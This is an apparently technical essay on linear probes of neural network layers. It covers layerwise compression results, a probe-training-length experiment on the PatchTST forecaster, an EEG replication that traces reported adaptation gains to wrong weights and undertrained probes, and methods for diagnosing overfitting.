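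A network can fit its training data without following the law. He and Su compared two networks with about the same training loss and accuracy, only one of which followed it. *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks* (Shi, Pan and Dokmanić, 2024) identifies some of the conditions that determine how evenly the layers contribute to separating the classes. With a more nonlinear activation function, deeper layers did more of the separating. With more training noise, such as from wrong labels, higher learning rates or smaller batches, shallow layers did more. Test accuracy was highest when the layers contributed about equally.

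Clusters can keep tightening after a linear boundary separates them, so a law for $D$ is not a law for probe accuracy. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues observed this in *The Tunnel Effect* (2023), in networks trained on smaller image datasets. In VGG-19, a 19-layer network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a probe on layer 7 reached 98% of the network's final accuracy. The later layers, which they call the tunnel, mostly compressed the activations into fewer dimensions. When they made fully connected networks deeper, the tunnel grew longer but still began at the fourth layer.

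When Masarczyk and colleagues reset the layers in the tunnel to their untrained weights, the network's performance fell sharply, so those layers do contribute. A flat layer curve can therefore come from layers the network needs, as well as from layers it bypasses, like the unused half of Alain and Bengio's 128-layer network.

Probe accuracy levels off at deeper layers when the task is harder. ResNet-34 reached 95% of its final accuracy at layer 20 on CIFAR-10, but only at layer 29 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, found a similar difference when comparing two sets of labels on the same network. Probes on a ResNet-152 kept improving until about layer 151 when they had to distinguish 300 ImageNet classes, but levelled off around layer 124 when they only had to tell animals from objects. In a vision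 transformer, the plateau began around block 18 for the 300 classes and block 11 for animals versus objects. The difficulty of ImageNet's 1,000 classes may therefore explain much of the steady rise that Alain and Bengio saw in ResNet-50 and Inception v3.

### A theorem about compression

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination*, prove a result similar to He and Su's law, but for networks made only of linear layers. Their compression measure $C_l$ is the total variance within classes divided by the total variance between class means, so it falls as the classes tighten. From one layer to the next, and leaving out constants,

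$$\frac{C_{l+1}}{C_l} \approx \frac{\varepsilon^2}{n^{1/L}},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples per class and $L$ is the number of layers. Each layer stretches the few directions that distinguish the classes by a factor of about $n^{1/(2L)}$ and multiplies most others by about $\varepsilon$, which is less than 1. Variances change by the squares of these factors, which gives the ratio. In one of their simulated settings, with $\varepsilon = 0.3$, $n = 10$ and $L = 6$, the formula gives about 0.06, so $C$ falls by a factor of about 16 at each layer. Wang and colleagues also show that a lower bound on the angles between class means rises linearly with depth.

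The proof needs strong assumptions. The classes must be the same size, and the training examples must be nearly at right angles to one another, which requires at least as many input dimensions as examples. The trained weights must be the smallest that fit the data, nearly balanced between layers, and close to low rank. Wang and colleagues derive these properties of the weights only for a special case of gradient descent, though their experiments suggest the properties hold approximately in other settings.

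These assumptions make the classes linearly separable at the input. A converged probe could then classify every training example correctly at any layer, so the theorem can't explain why training accuracy rises with depth. It describes what may happen after the classes become separable. Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer ReLU network on CIFAR-10. The probes' training accuracy rose quickly in the first few layers and then nearly levelled off, while the later layers kept compressing each class. Replacing the last five layers with linear ones gave much the same pattern.

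Compression should also affect how fast a probe trains. As the variation within each class shrinks, more of the remaining variation lies in directions that distinguish the classes, and a probe learns high-variance directions first. Probes on deep layers may therefore reach their final accuracy in fewer steps, even when a fully trained probe on a shallower layer would be just as accurate on the training data. This follows from the theory of gradient descent, not from a measurement by Wang and colleagues.

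### Unequal inputs and familiar labels

Pooling made the comparison between layers uneven in Alain and Bengio's ImageNet experiments. It left ResNet-50's early blocks with fewer features than its last ones. It also discarded the position of each pattern, which probably hurts probes on early layers more. The average amount of some edge in a photograph is weak evidence of what the photograph shows, whereas a deep channel may respond to a whole object wherever it appears. At the input, pooling leaves only three numbers, one for each colour channel, so an error of 0.99 there shows very little about how well a linear classifier could do with all the pixels.

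Each Inception v3 probe used 1,000 random features from its layer, which made the probes the same size but meant that they used different shares of their layers. The sample was a quarter of a layer with 4,000 features, but about 0.2% of one with 426,320. Alain and Bengio acknowledged that there was no simple, fair solution, but noted that 13 of the 17 probes used layers with more than 100,000 features, which makes those layers reasonably comparable. The MNIST network was small enough to probe without sampling features, and its error also fell with depth. The downward trend is therefore more certain than the size of the gap between any two layers.

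The choice of labels matters more for interpreting the results. All these probes predicted the classes their host network was trained to predict, so accuracy was bound to be high near the output of a successful network. Training does not push accuracy up in this way for other labels. When Masarczyk and colleagues used probes to predict ten CIFAR-100 classes from the layers of networks trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy usually peaked just before the tunnel and then declined.

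## A direct test in a time-series transformer: accuracy from 1,000 to 80,000 probe steps

Alain and Bengio's layer curves give one score per layer, so they can't show whether some probes were closer than others to their final accuracy. Kim and Kim measured this in PatchTST by training probes at successive points in the network for up to 80,000 steps.

They mainly wanted to know whether attention or the feed-forward network makes properties of the data readable by a linear probe. To measure each component's contribution, they subtract the accuracy of the probe before it from the accuracy of the probe after it. If one probe is further from convergence than the other, this measurement is wrong.

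### The forecaster and its three read-out points

*A Time Series is Worth 64 Words* (Nie, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) introduced PatchTST. The version that Kim and Kim probed takes 336 consecutive readings of one variable and predicts the next 96. It rescales the readings to zero mean and unit standard deviation, then cuts them into overlapping patches of 16, with a new patch starting every eight readings. With a little padding at the end, this gives 42 patches, each of which becomes a token. If a dataset has several variables, the same network processes each one separately.

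The embedding turns a patch $x$ into the vector $W_P x + w_{\mathrm{pos}}$, where $w_{\mathrm{pos}}$ depends only on the patch's position. Three transformer blocks follow, and a final linear layer computes the forecast. The fullest results are for ETTm1, which contains seven variables recorded every 15 minutes at a power-grid transformer. On this dataset, each token's vector has 128 coordinates.

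The step-count experiment probes the network at the embedding, after the first attention layer and after the first feed-forward network. The last two probes read the residual stream after the component's output has been added and batch normalisation applied. In a trained network, batch normalisation only shifts and rescales each coordinate, so it can't change what a converged linear probe could extract, but it can change how fast the probe learns.

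### The labels and the recipe

Each of the three main labels sorts patches into quarters by one statistic, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. Volatility is the variance of a patch's 16 readings. Difference energy is the mean squared change from one reading to the next, which is larger for jagged patches. Spectral entropy is $-\sum_k q_k\log q_k$, where $q_k$ is the share of the patch's power at frequency $k$. It is low for a clean oscillation and high for noise.

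A linear probe on the embedding should do badly on all three statistics. Turning a patch upside down leaves them unchanged but reverses the sign of every weighted sum of its readings, so the network needs a nonlinear step to make the statistics linearly readable. Whether a patch rises from its first reading to its last does depend on a weighted sum, and a probe on the ETTm1 embedding predicts it with 99.6% accuracy.

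On ETTm1, each probe has 516 parameters. Kim and Kim trained the probes with Adam at a learning rate of 0.001. They collected 210,000 tokens and split them at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing. Each step uses 32,768 training tokens. The standard run lasts 30,000 steps, with a test every 500. They averaged nine runs, pairing each of three separately trained copies of PatchTST with each of three random seeds for the probe.

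The training tokens fill only about five batches, so 1,000 steps amount to about 195 probe epochs and 30,000 steps to roughly 5,900. Reblitz-Richardson's 50-epoch limit for language-model probes would stop these probes after about 256 steps.

### Accuracy at seven step counts

For the step-count experiment, Kim and Kim retrained the probes and extended the runs to 80,000 steps. The table shows the probes' accuracy on ETTm1, in per cent.

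| Label | Read-out point | 1k | 5k | 10k | 20k | 30k | 50k | 80k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility | Embedding | 38.6 | 38.7 | 38.7 | 38.7 | 38.7 | 38.7 | 38.7 |
| Volatility | After attention | 43.9 | 46.8 | 47.9 | 48.7 | 49.2 | 49.7 | 50.2 |
| Volatility | After feed-forward | 70.2 | 79.7 | 81.6 | 83.0 | 83.8 | 84.6 | 85.4 |
| Difference energy | Embedding | 41.4 | 41.5 | 41.5 | 41.5 | 41.5 | 41.5 | 41.5 |
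| Difference energy | After attention | 49.6 | 52.8 | 54.1 | 55.1 | 55.7 | 56.5 | 57.1 |
| Difference energy | After feed-forward | 54.6 | 61.2 | 63.5 | 65.3 | 66.2 | 67.2 | 68.0 |
| Spectral entropy | Embedding | 28.4 | 29.8 | 30.0 | 30.2 | 30.2 | 30.3 | 30.4 |
| Spectral entropy | After attention | 41.5 | 44.4 | 45.5 | 46.5 | 47.1 | 47.8 | 48.4 |
| Spectral entropy | After feed-forward | 68.2 | 75.9 | 77.9 | 79.4 | 80.1 | 80.9 | 81.5 |

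The embedding probes converged first, although the one for spectral entropy took a few thousand steps. This fits the theory of gradient descent, in which a probe converges quickly if no linear function of the activations predicts its label well.

The other six probes were still improving at 80,000 steps. Between 30,000 and 80,000 steps, accuracy after the feed-forward network rose by 1.6 points for volatility, 1.8 for difference energy and 1.4 for spectral entropy. The volatility probe gained 0.8 points between 30,000 and 50,000 steps and another 0.8 between 50,000 and 80,000. Both gains equal slightly more than one point per doubling of the step count, with no sign of a plateau, although Kim and Kim describe 30,000 steps as a balance between near-saturation and the amount of computation.

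The deepest probes were not clearly the slowest to converge. Over the same 50,000 steps, the probes after attention gained 1.0, 1.4 and 1.3 points, nearly as much as the deeper probes after the feed-forward network, although they improved far less overall. By step 30,000, the probes after attention had made 81% to 84% of their total improvement between steps 1,000 and 80,000, compared with 87% to 89% for the deeper probes.

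### Why accuracy was still rising

Kim and Kim attribute the late gains to the growth of the probe's weights under cross-entropy with no penalty on large weights. On separable data, this growth has no limit. Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression*, analyse the general case, in which a boundary can cleanly separate some examples but not others. They prove that gradient descent keeps increasing the weights, in proportion to $\log t$, only in directions that separate the first group. In the directions spanned by the remaining examples, the weights converge to finite values.

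A probe with 516 parameters and about 85% accuracy is very unlikely to separate 168,000 training tokens perfectly, so most or all of its weights probably have finite optimal values. Ji and Telgarsky's proof covers two classes and plain gradient descent, but whether a finite minimum exists depends on the data and the loss, not on the optimiser.

Larger weights also can't raise accuracy by themselves, because multiplying $W$ and $b$ by the same positive number leaves every prediction unchanged. Accuracy can improve only if the boundaries move. More likely, the probe was still moving along flat directions of the loss towards a distant minimum, and its weights grew on the way. Adam's step size may have contributed. At a learning rate of 0.001, a weight moves by at most about 1 over 1,000 steps, so a weight that has to reach 30 needs at least about 30,000 steps. Refitting the probes with L-BFGS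 and a small penalty on the weights would test this explanation, because the solver could get close to the minimum.

### Whether longer training changes the ranking

At every step count on ETTm1, the feed-forward network added more accuracy than attention for volatility and spectral entropy, while attention added more for difference energy. For volatility, the ratio of the feed-forward network's contribution to attention's fell from 5.0 at 1,000 probe steps to 3.3 at 30,000 and 3.1 at 80,000.

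Kim and Kim repeated the comparison on three more datasets. The leading component for each label stayed the same from 5,000 steps onwards, but on the Weather dataset it changed before then. There, attention led on volatility by 1.4 points at 1,000 steps, but the feed-forward network led by 2.8 points at 5,000 and by 7.4 at 80,000. Stopping at 1,000 steps would therefore have led researchers to identify the wrong component. Accuracy after the feed-forward network rose by up to 3.0 points between 30,000 and 80,000 steps on these datasets, more than on ETTm1.

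The experiment covers only the first block. In the standard 30,000-step runs on ETTm1, no later attention layer or feed-forward network changed accuracy on the three labels by more than 1.9 points. These changes are about as large as the gains from late in probe training, so training the probes for longer could change how the later read-out points rank by accuracy.

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports similar stability when the penalty on the probe's weights changes. A strong penalty has an effect similar to stopping early, since both keep the weights small. The study found a sharp rise in accuracy between layers 8 and 9 of TabPFNv2, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. The average rise across 45 datasets stayed between 29 and 32 points when the researchers varied the penalty's strength 10,000-fold. A gap of 30 points is much harder to overturn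 than the 1.4-point lead on Weather.

Too little training data can also reverse a comparison. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) compared predictors of whether generated movements were balanced. In a pilot study with 64 prompts, a predictor with a single feature scored 0.832, while the best layer's probe, which had 512 features, scored 0.814. The probe overtook the simpler predictor only when the number of training prompts reached a point between 52 and 100. The paper concludes that a lead is evidence about the model only if it persists as the data grow. Kim and Kim's experiment applies the same standard to training steps.

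### Random labels and a nonlinear probe

Kim and Kim also checked their procedure by training probes on four random classes. In PatchTST, accuracy averaged between 25.1% and 25.6% at every read-out point on every dataset, close to the 25% expected by chance, so it is unlikely that an error in the procedure was revealing the test labels. As Kim and Kim acknowledge, this check does not measure how much the probes could memorise, because memorising random training labels does not help a probe predict independently drawn test labels. Control tasks that do measure memorisation assign their labels differently.

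The second check replaced the linear probe with one that had a 128-unit hidden layer and trained it in the same way. On the ETTm1 embedding, this probe reached 99.0% accuracy for volatility, 98.6% for difference energy and 98.5% for spectral entropy. Its accuracy changed by no more than 0.3 points across the first feed-forward network.

The embedding preserves all 16 readings, so the later rise in linear accuracy on volatility, from 39% to 85%, can't come from new information about the patch. The first block, mostly through its feed-forward network, puts existing information into a form that a linear function can use. This form is relevant to the forecast because PatchTST's forecasting layer is linear.

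Some information becomes harder for a linear probe to read deeper in the same network. On ETTm1, the probe's accuracy at identifying which quarter of the input window a patch comes from falls from 100.0% at the embedding to 69.5% after the third block.

Gains in probe accuracy also do not measure how much the forecaster relies on a component. On ETTm2, a related dataset, attention in the first block raised average probe accuracy on the three main labels by only 0.2 points, but disabling attention throughout the trained model increased its forecasting error by 11.4%.

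### Reporting the best test score

For the main results, Kim and Kim report the highest of the 60 test scores from each 30,000-step run. *Checkpoint Selection and Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2026) shows why this can raise the reported score but not lower it. It selects one checkpoint on each of two pools of data, then compares the checkpoints' average score on the pools used to select them with their average after swapping the pools. The first average can't be lower, because each checkpoint is the best available on its own pool, so the result of interest is the size of the difference.

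In Kim and Kim's random-label probes, the reported scores for PatchTST average 25.3%. The expected accuracy is exactly 25%, so choosing the best score seems to add about 0.3 points. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) measured the same bias in automated model selection across 58 datasets and found 0.11 points with two candidates and 0.27 with 80. The bias is too small to explain the late gains or the feed-forward network's large lead on volatility.

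The inflation from choosing a checkpoint on test data can be larger in other settings. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the best checkpoint beat the final one by 1.33 points on the test items used to choose it, but by only 0.05 points on the others. Choosing the best layer on test data causes the same problem, and *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) found that it overstated probe accuracy by 0.1 to 1.9 points, depending on the task.

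Kim and Kim don't say whether each column of their step-count results gives the accuracy at that step or the best accuracy up to that step. If it is the best so far, the curves could not have fallen even if the probes had begun to overfit.

The random split of the data is a bigger concern. Kim and Kim started each input window one reading after the previous one. On ETTm1, their 5,000 windows come from about 11 days of recordings and contain only around 7,000 distinct stretches of 16 readings. Each stretch appears about 28 times on average, with slightly different rescaling, so almost every test token has near-copies in the training set.

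*Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) tested how much such overlap can matter. With a random split, starting successive windows 100 readings apart instead of 2 lowered class-averaged precision by a median of 0.256, partly because it left fewer training examples.

Because of the overlap, the test accuracy of Kim and Kim's probes may be close to their training accuracy. The late gains show that the probes were still fitting these 11 days better, but they are weak evidence that the probes would predict other days better. The overlap is less of a problem for the ranking of read-out points, because all the probes used the same tokens. Testing on later recordings, separated from the training windows by a gap, would remove the overlap.

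## When a short probe recipe changes the result: an EEG replication

In PatchTST, training the probes for longer raised their scores but rarely changed which component ranked first. Probe training mattered more in a dispute over EEG, the recording of brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. Dani and Liebe (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Self-Supervised Adaptation for EEG-FM under Fixed Computational Budgets*, reported that a little extra training of two EEG models made seizures far easier for a linear probe to detect. Johny and Sankoorikal tried to reproduce the gains and found that the probe's training was only one of several causes.

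### The reported gains

The task uses CHB-MIT, a set of EEG recordings from children with epilepsy, cut into ten-second windows. The probe predicts whether a window shows a seizure. Dani and Liebe tested two pretrained encoders, BIOT and CBraMod. BIOT was trained by contrasting recordings with one another, and CBraMod by filling in hidden parts of a recording. They continued training each encoder with its original objective on unlabelled CHB-MIT recordings, updating only the last block. They then froze the encoder and trained a probe on its output for 10 epochs.

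The baseline was a probe trained in the same way on the original encoder, so the comparison is between two encoders rather than two layers. Adaptation raised AUROC from 46.9 to 83.1 for BIOT and from 54.1 to 83.7 for CBraMod, where chance is 50.

Dani and Liebe concluded that the frozen encoders failed to capture the patterns that mark rare events such as seizures, and noted that the result held for all five random seeds. But all five runs used the same code and probe recipe, so they couldn't reveal a fault in either.

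### The wrong weights and the wrong output

Johny and Sankoorikal found that the released code used pretrained weights for the baseline but used random weights for adaptation unless the user filled in a setting that was missing from every supplied configuration file.

With this default and a linear probe, their own version of the experiment gave BIOT a gain of 38.1 points. Starting both encoders from the pretrained weights reduced the gain to 0.5 points, so almost all of the apparent gain came from comparing a random encoder with a pretrained one. Adaptation barely changed the random encoder's score, which rose from 90.1 to 90.2.

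CBraMod had a second problem. The probe's input was the output of a final linear layer that converts the encoder's activations back into an EEG signal, and dropout was on. Dropout randomly sets some activations to zero, which helps when training a network but only adds noise to the inputs of a probe on a frozen one. The table shows AUROC with the pretrained weights loaded for both encoders.

| Output read by the probe | Dropout | Original CBraMod | Adapted CBraMod | Gain |
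|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction layer | On | 65.4 | 74.0 | +8.7 |
| Reconstruction layer | Off | 83.3 | 85.4 | +2.1 |
| Encoder | On | 87.1 | 87.5 | +0.4 |
| Encoder | Off | 92.0 | 92.0 | +0.01 |

With both problems fixed, the original CBraMod scored higher than the adapted version did in Dani and Liebe's paper. Under the same conditions, BIOT's gain was −0.6 points (95% interval −3.8 to 2.6).

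Slow probe training may have contributed to the low scores in the first row. The reconstruction layer stretches some directions about 8 million times as much as others, and its outputs had a standard deviation of only 0.057 on a sample of windows. Even if a fully trained probe could recover the seizure signal from such activations, one trained for 10 epochs might not.

Johny and Sankoorikal could not confirm which settings produced the published numbers. None of the configurations they tried reproduced the whole results table, and Dani and Liebe had not answered their questions by 16 November 2026.

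### Gains that depended on 10 epochs

The original test set contained only two patients, so Johny and Sankoorikal also ran five rotations, each holding out a different group of patients. They did this on CHB-MIT and on Siena, a dataset of 14 patients. They also corrected the labels, which had marked a window as positive only if a seizure started or ended inside it.

Under the 10-epoch recipe, CBraMod still gained almost nothing, but BIOT gained up to 9.2 points in the main runs. Stronger adaptation on Siena, at about 33 times the learning rate, produced gains of 21.1 and 21.5 points. These encoders had the correct starting weights, and the probes read the correct output with dropout off.

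Johny and Sankoorikal then retrained the probes on the same kinds of frozen features. For each encoder, they tried the same six learning rates and five strengths of weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. Each of the 30 configurations could run for up to 500 epochs but stopped after 20 epochs without a meaningful improvement in validation AUROC. They used validation data to choose the configuration and epoch before looking at the test score.

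| BIOT comparison, unstandardised features | Gain with fixed recipe | Gain with tuned probes | 95% interval after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHB-MIT rotations | +1.9 | −0.5 | −2.3 to 1.4 |
| Siena rotations | +9.2 | +1.7 | −1.0 to 4.4 |
| Siena rotations, filtered signal | +4.1 | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.6 |
| Original split, BIOT's own input scaling | +8.8 | +0.6 | −0.01 to 1.3 |
| Siena, stronger adaptation, 4,174 windows | +21.1 | +2.4 | −5.3 to 10.0 |
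| Siena, stronger adaptation, all available windows | +21.5 | +3.1 | −5.1 to 11.2 |

Tuning shrank the gains by raising the baselines. The original BIOT's score on the Siena rotations rose from 51.3 to 73.6. Both probes had been poorly trained under the fixed recipe, one somewhat worse than the other.

The last two rows are less certain than the rest. Their fixed-recipe gains come from one run per rotation and their tuned gains from three, and their intervals are wide enough to include a benefit of several points.

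### The 18 tuned comparisons

The main tuned analysis compares an original encoder with an adapted one 18 times. It covers both models in four settings and BIOT alone in a fifth, each with raw and standardised features. The estimated effects range from −1.1 to +5.7 points. The two stronger adaptations are analysed separately.

Johny and Sankoorikal called two encoders equivalent if the 90% interval for the difference lay entirely within 3 points of zero. Of the 18 comparisons, 14 met this criterion. However, the rotations share many training patients, so their results are not independent. Widening the intervals to allow for this reduced the count to 12, and no positive effect then had a 95% interval that excluded zero.

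The six unresolved comparisons are listed below, with adjusted intervals for the rotations.

| Setting | Model | Features | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original split | BIOT | Standardised | −0.5 | −8.9 to 7.9 |
| Original split, BIOT's own input scaling | BIOT | Standardised | +5.7 | −1.0 to 12.3 |
| CHB-MIT rotations | CBraMod | Raw | +0.3 | −11.1 to 11.8 |
| Siena rotations | BIOT | Raw | +1.7 | −1.0 to 4.4 |
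| Siena rotations | BIOT | Standardised | +1.7 | −0.7 to 4.1 |
| Siena rotations, filtered signal | BIOT | Standardised | +1.3 | −6.0 to 8.7 |

These intervals rule out gains of the size first reported, but not smaller ones that might matter in a clinic. The 3-point margin has no clinical basis, and with a margin of 1 point only two comparisons would count as equivalent. On the original split, the intervals measure variation between training runs on the same two test patients, so they give little information about new patients.

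### A numerical test of convergence

Early stopping shows that validation AUROC has stopped improving, but it doesn't show that the probe has reached its minimum. The search range may also have been too narrow, since 864 of the 1,010 selected probes used a learning rate or weight decay at the edge of the permitted range, and 428 used the highest learning rate. An earlier search with 16 configurations gave effects from −4.4 to +0.9, so the result still depended on the size of the search.

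Johny and Sankoorikal therefore fitted L2-regularised logistic regression to BIOT's features on both the original split, with BIOT's own input scaling, and the Siena rotations. Each fit minimises the average cross-entropy plus the penalty $\lVert w\rVert^2/(2Cn)$, where $n$ is the number of training windows and a smaller $C$ means a stronger penalty.

For each set of features, the replication used seven values of $C$ from $10^{-4}$ to $10^2$. The L-BFGS solver had a tolerance of $10^{-6}$ and a cap of 20,000 iterations. A fit counted as converged only if it stopped before the cap without a warning and the largest entry of the gradient was below $10^{-5}$. $C$ was then selected by validation AUROC. With 20 runs, three encoders (the original, one adapted on EEG and one adapted on random noise) and two versions of the features, there were 120 selected probes from 840 candidates, all of which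 met the convergence criterion.

The threshold applies to the gradient of the average loss. The original split has 286,964 training windows, so a gradient of $10^{-5}$ for the average loss is equivalent to about 2.9 for the summed loss. Software that minimises the summed loss could therefore reach the same probe without meeting the threshold.

A small gradient also puts a tighter bound on the distance to the best weights when the penalty is strong. Leaving the offset aside, the penalty gives the loss a curvature of at least $1/(Cn)$ in every direction, so this distance is at most $Cn$ times the length of the gradient. BIOT's probe has 256 weights, so a gradient that meets the threshold has a length of at most 0.00016. On the original split, this puts the weights within 0.005 of the minimum when $C$ is $10^{-4}$, but when $C$ is 100 the bound is about 4,600, which is too loose to be useful.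 The true distance is probably much smaller, because the cross-entropy adds curvature of its own, but the gradient test alone doesn't show this.

As a second check, Johny and Sankoorikal refitted all 120 selected probes with a tolerance of $10^{-9}$, and no probe's validation AUROC changed by as much as 0.1 points. They note that this shows the validation score is stable, but doesn't show whether the weights or individual predictions are.

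None of the eight comparisons showed a gain from adapting on EEG, whether against the original encoder or the one adapted on noise. On the original split with raw features, the gain over the original encoder was 0.19 points (−1.3 to 1.7), compared with 8.8 under the fixed recipe. Five comparisons showed equivalence. The other three, all on Siena, were unresolved, and the widest interval allowed a gain of up to 10.8 points.

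The check makes it unlikely that stopping the optimiser too soon hid a large gain in these two settings. Johny and Sankoorikal say it does not establish the best possible test performance or show that the earlier searches converged. In 45 of the 120 selected probes, $C$ was at the edge of its range, so a better value may lie outside it. They designed the check after seeing the earlier results and do not present it as an independent replication.

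### Whether unequal convergence explains the gains

Ten epochs on the original split give each encoder's probe about 11,200 updates. If the encoders' activations differ in scale or conditioning, one probe may still end up closer to convergence than the other.

Rare classes make this worse. Only 0.66% of the training windows are positive, and once a probe has learned this base rate, the factor $p(1-p)$ in the curvature is typically about 38 times smaller than at the start of training.

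The clearest evidence comes from comparing pretrained and random BIOT on the original split. The random encoder's activations were 3.5 to 11 times as large as the pretrained encoder's, depending on the dataset.

| Probe | Pretrained BIOT | Random BIOT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 epochs, raw features | 55.0 | 90.1 | 35.1 |
| 10 epochs, standardised features | 79.1 | 88.4 | 9.3 |
| Logistic regression, standardised features | 84.0 | 89.1 | 5.1 |

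About 30 of the 35 points therefore depended on how the probe was trained. Undertraining the probe contributed to the main result by making the pretrained baseline look much worse than the random encoder that replaced it.

Scale can't be the whole explanation, though. Across the five CHB-MIT rotations, random features led by an average of only 2.0 points under the fixed recipe, despite a similar difference in scale. The choice of test patients also mattered.

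The best evidence about the gains from adaptation itself comes from Johny and Sankoorikal's test with standardised features and the same 10-epoch limit. BIOT's gain on Siena fell from 9.2 to 1.7 points. The gains from stronger adaptation fell from 21.1 to 3.2 and from 21.5 to 3.6, with one run per rotation both before and after standardising, so the number of runs can't explain the drop. Many of the raw-feature probes were also still improving when training stopped. In one set of 90 fits on pretrained BIOT, 58 had their best validation score at the final epoch.

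The experiment with random noise supports the same conclusion. Adapting BIOT on noise instead of EEG produced 7.6 of the 9.2 points on Siena. Noise contains no information about seizures, so adaptation probably changed the activations in some general way that made the probe's task easier.

It is still unclear what that change was. The scale measurements compare pretrained activations with random ones, so they don't show how much adaptation changed the scale. Neither standardisation nor the tuned search isolates the effect of convergence, because standardisation alters the mean, scale and conditioning together, as well as the effect of weight decay, and the search varied the learning rate, weight decay and training time at once.

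Some scores also seem too low to be explained by undertraining alone. With BIOT's own input scaling, the fixed-recipe probes on the original split scored 33.1 before adaptation and 41.9 after, whereas a probe that had learned nothing should average about 50. These probes had probably learned patterns that were reversed in the two test patients, and further training corrected them.

### Equal tuning

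The same search can select different settings for different encoders. *geo-eval-harness* (Lehmann, Robinson and colleagues, 2026), a system for comparing models on satellite and aerial images, used the same penalised loss as Johny and Sankoorikal. Across five models and five datasets, fixing $C$ at 1 instead of tuning it lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average and by 7.8 in the worst case. The median best value of $C$ was about 0.006 for one model and 2.5 for another, so any single value would favour some models over others.

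They also compared L-BFGS with Adam on ten pairs of models and datasets. When they tried 12 learning rates for each value of $C$, Adam did about as well as L-BFGS, averaging 79.7% accuracy against 80.0%. But the Adam search took 72.5 minutes and the L-BFGS search took 1.4 minutes, mainly because L-BFGS needs no learning rate.

Standardisation can also be part of the search. *Position* (2026), which proposes standards for evaluating models of heart recordings, uses validation data to choose whether to standardise the features, how strong to make the penalty and whether to give rare classes more weight. It then trains each logistic regression to convergence, with a cap of 10,000 iterations.

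Normalising the features and keeping one recipe takes less compute. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021) used batch normalisation in this way to compare versions of its image model without searching for a new learning rate each time. For pretrained BIOT on the original split, standardising the features recovered 24 of the 29 points separating the 10-epoch probe from logistic regression.

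## How overfitting is checked: training curves, random labels and data efficiency

Many of BIOT's probes scored badly because training stopped too soon. A probe can also have the opposite problem, overfitting, where it learns details of its training examples that don't carry over to new ones. Experimenters check for this by plotting the probe's loss and accuracy on the training and validation sets after each epoch. These curves show whether a probe has memorised individual examples, but not whether it has memorised something the two sets share, such as which label goes with which word.

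### What the curves show

| State of the probe | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still improving | Falling | Falling | Rising |
| Settled | Flat | Flat | Flat |
| Memorising | Falling | Rising | Falling |
| Overconfident | Falling | Rising | Flat or rising |

While both losses are falling, the probe needs more steps or a higher learning rate. Early stopping can end training too soon if progress is slow or noisy and the rule allows too few epochs without improvement. In *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) allowed up to 2,000 epochs and stopped early only after 50 without improvement. An L2 penalty, which penalizes the squared weights, moves the minimum closer to zero, so a probe that starts near zero has a shorter distance to travel.

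Flat curves usually mean the probe has converged, but a very low learning rate can also flatten them. The experimenter can distinguish the two cases by raising the rate or refitting with L-BFGS. If training accuracy is also low, the L2 penalty may be too strong, which the experimenter can test by weakening it. Early stopping only saves computing time here.

When a probe is memorising, early stopping keeps the weights from the epoch with the best validation score. An L2 penalty mostly limits the probe's use of directions in which the activations vary little, because using them requires large weights. Those directions often help to single out individual training examples.

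Overconfidence is easy to mistake for memorising because the validation loss rises in both. Suppose a two-class probe is right on 90 of 100 validation examples, and every example has a score of size $s$, on the correct side for those 90 and on the wrong side for the other 10. The average loss is

$$0.9\log(1+e^{-s}) + 0.1\log(1+e^{s}).$$

The loss is 0.41 at $s=1$, 0.33 at $s=2$, 0.42 at $s=4$ and 0.80 at $s=8$, while accuracy stays at 90%. It is lowest at $s=\log 9$, or about 2.2, where the probe's confidence is also 90%. As the weights grow beyond that point, the ten mistakes raise the loss by more than the other examples lower it.

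Early stopping on validation loss would keep this probe near $s=2.2$, which is useful if the experimenter needs reliable probabilities. If only accuracy matters, it can end training too early, as it would have with Soudry and colleagues' image classifier. An L2 penalty limits weight growth directly. Dividing all the scores by a constant chosen on validation data also reduces overconfidence, without changing any predicted class.

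### Why perfect training accuracy means little

Take 400 examples with 4,096 activation coordinates each, the width of the language model Llama-3.1-8B, and label each one $+1$ or $-1$ by tossing a coin. Put the activations in the rows of a matrix $H$ and the labels in a vector $y$. Any weight vector that solves

$$Hw = y$$

classifies all 400 examples correctly. This is a system of 400 equations with 4,096 unknowns. If no example's activations are a weighted sum of the others', it always has a solution, such as $w = H^\top(HH^\top)^{-1}y$. A linear probe can therefore reach 100% training accuracy under every one of the $2^{400}$ possible labellings, or about $2.6\times10^{120}$. On new examples with coin-toss labels, its expected accuracy is 50%.

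A counting argument published by Thomas Cover in 1965 shows how many examples it takes to change this. It assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that no three lie on a line, no four on a plane, and so on up to the dimension of the space. For $n$ such points in $d$ dimensions, the number of labellings that a linear boundary with an offset can separate is

$$C(n,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{n-1}{k}.$$

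For four points in a plane, this gives 14 of the 16 labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions give opposite corners the same label and adjacent corners different ones, as in the earlier example of two coordinates that match or differ.

When $n$ is at most $d+1$, the sum includes every term of the binomial expansion and $C(n,d)=2^n$, so all labellings are separable. With 4,096 coordinates and 400 examples, perfect training accuracy is therefore no evidence that the labels are related to the activations. When $n=2(d+1)$, which is 8,194 examples here, exactly half of the labellings are separable. By 10,000 examples the share is practically zero, so perfect training accuracy would be strong evidence that the labels and activations are related.

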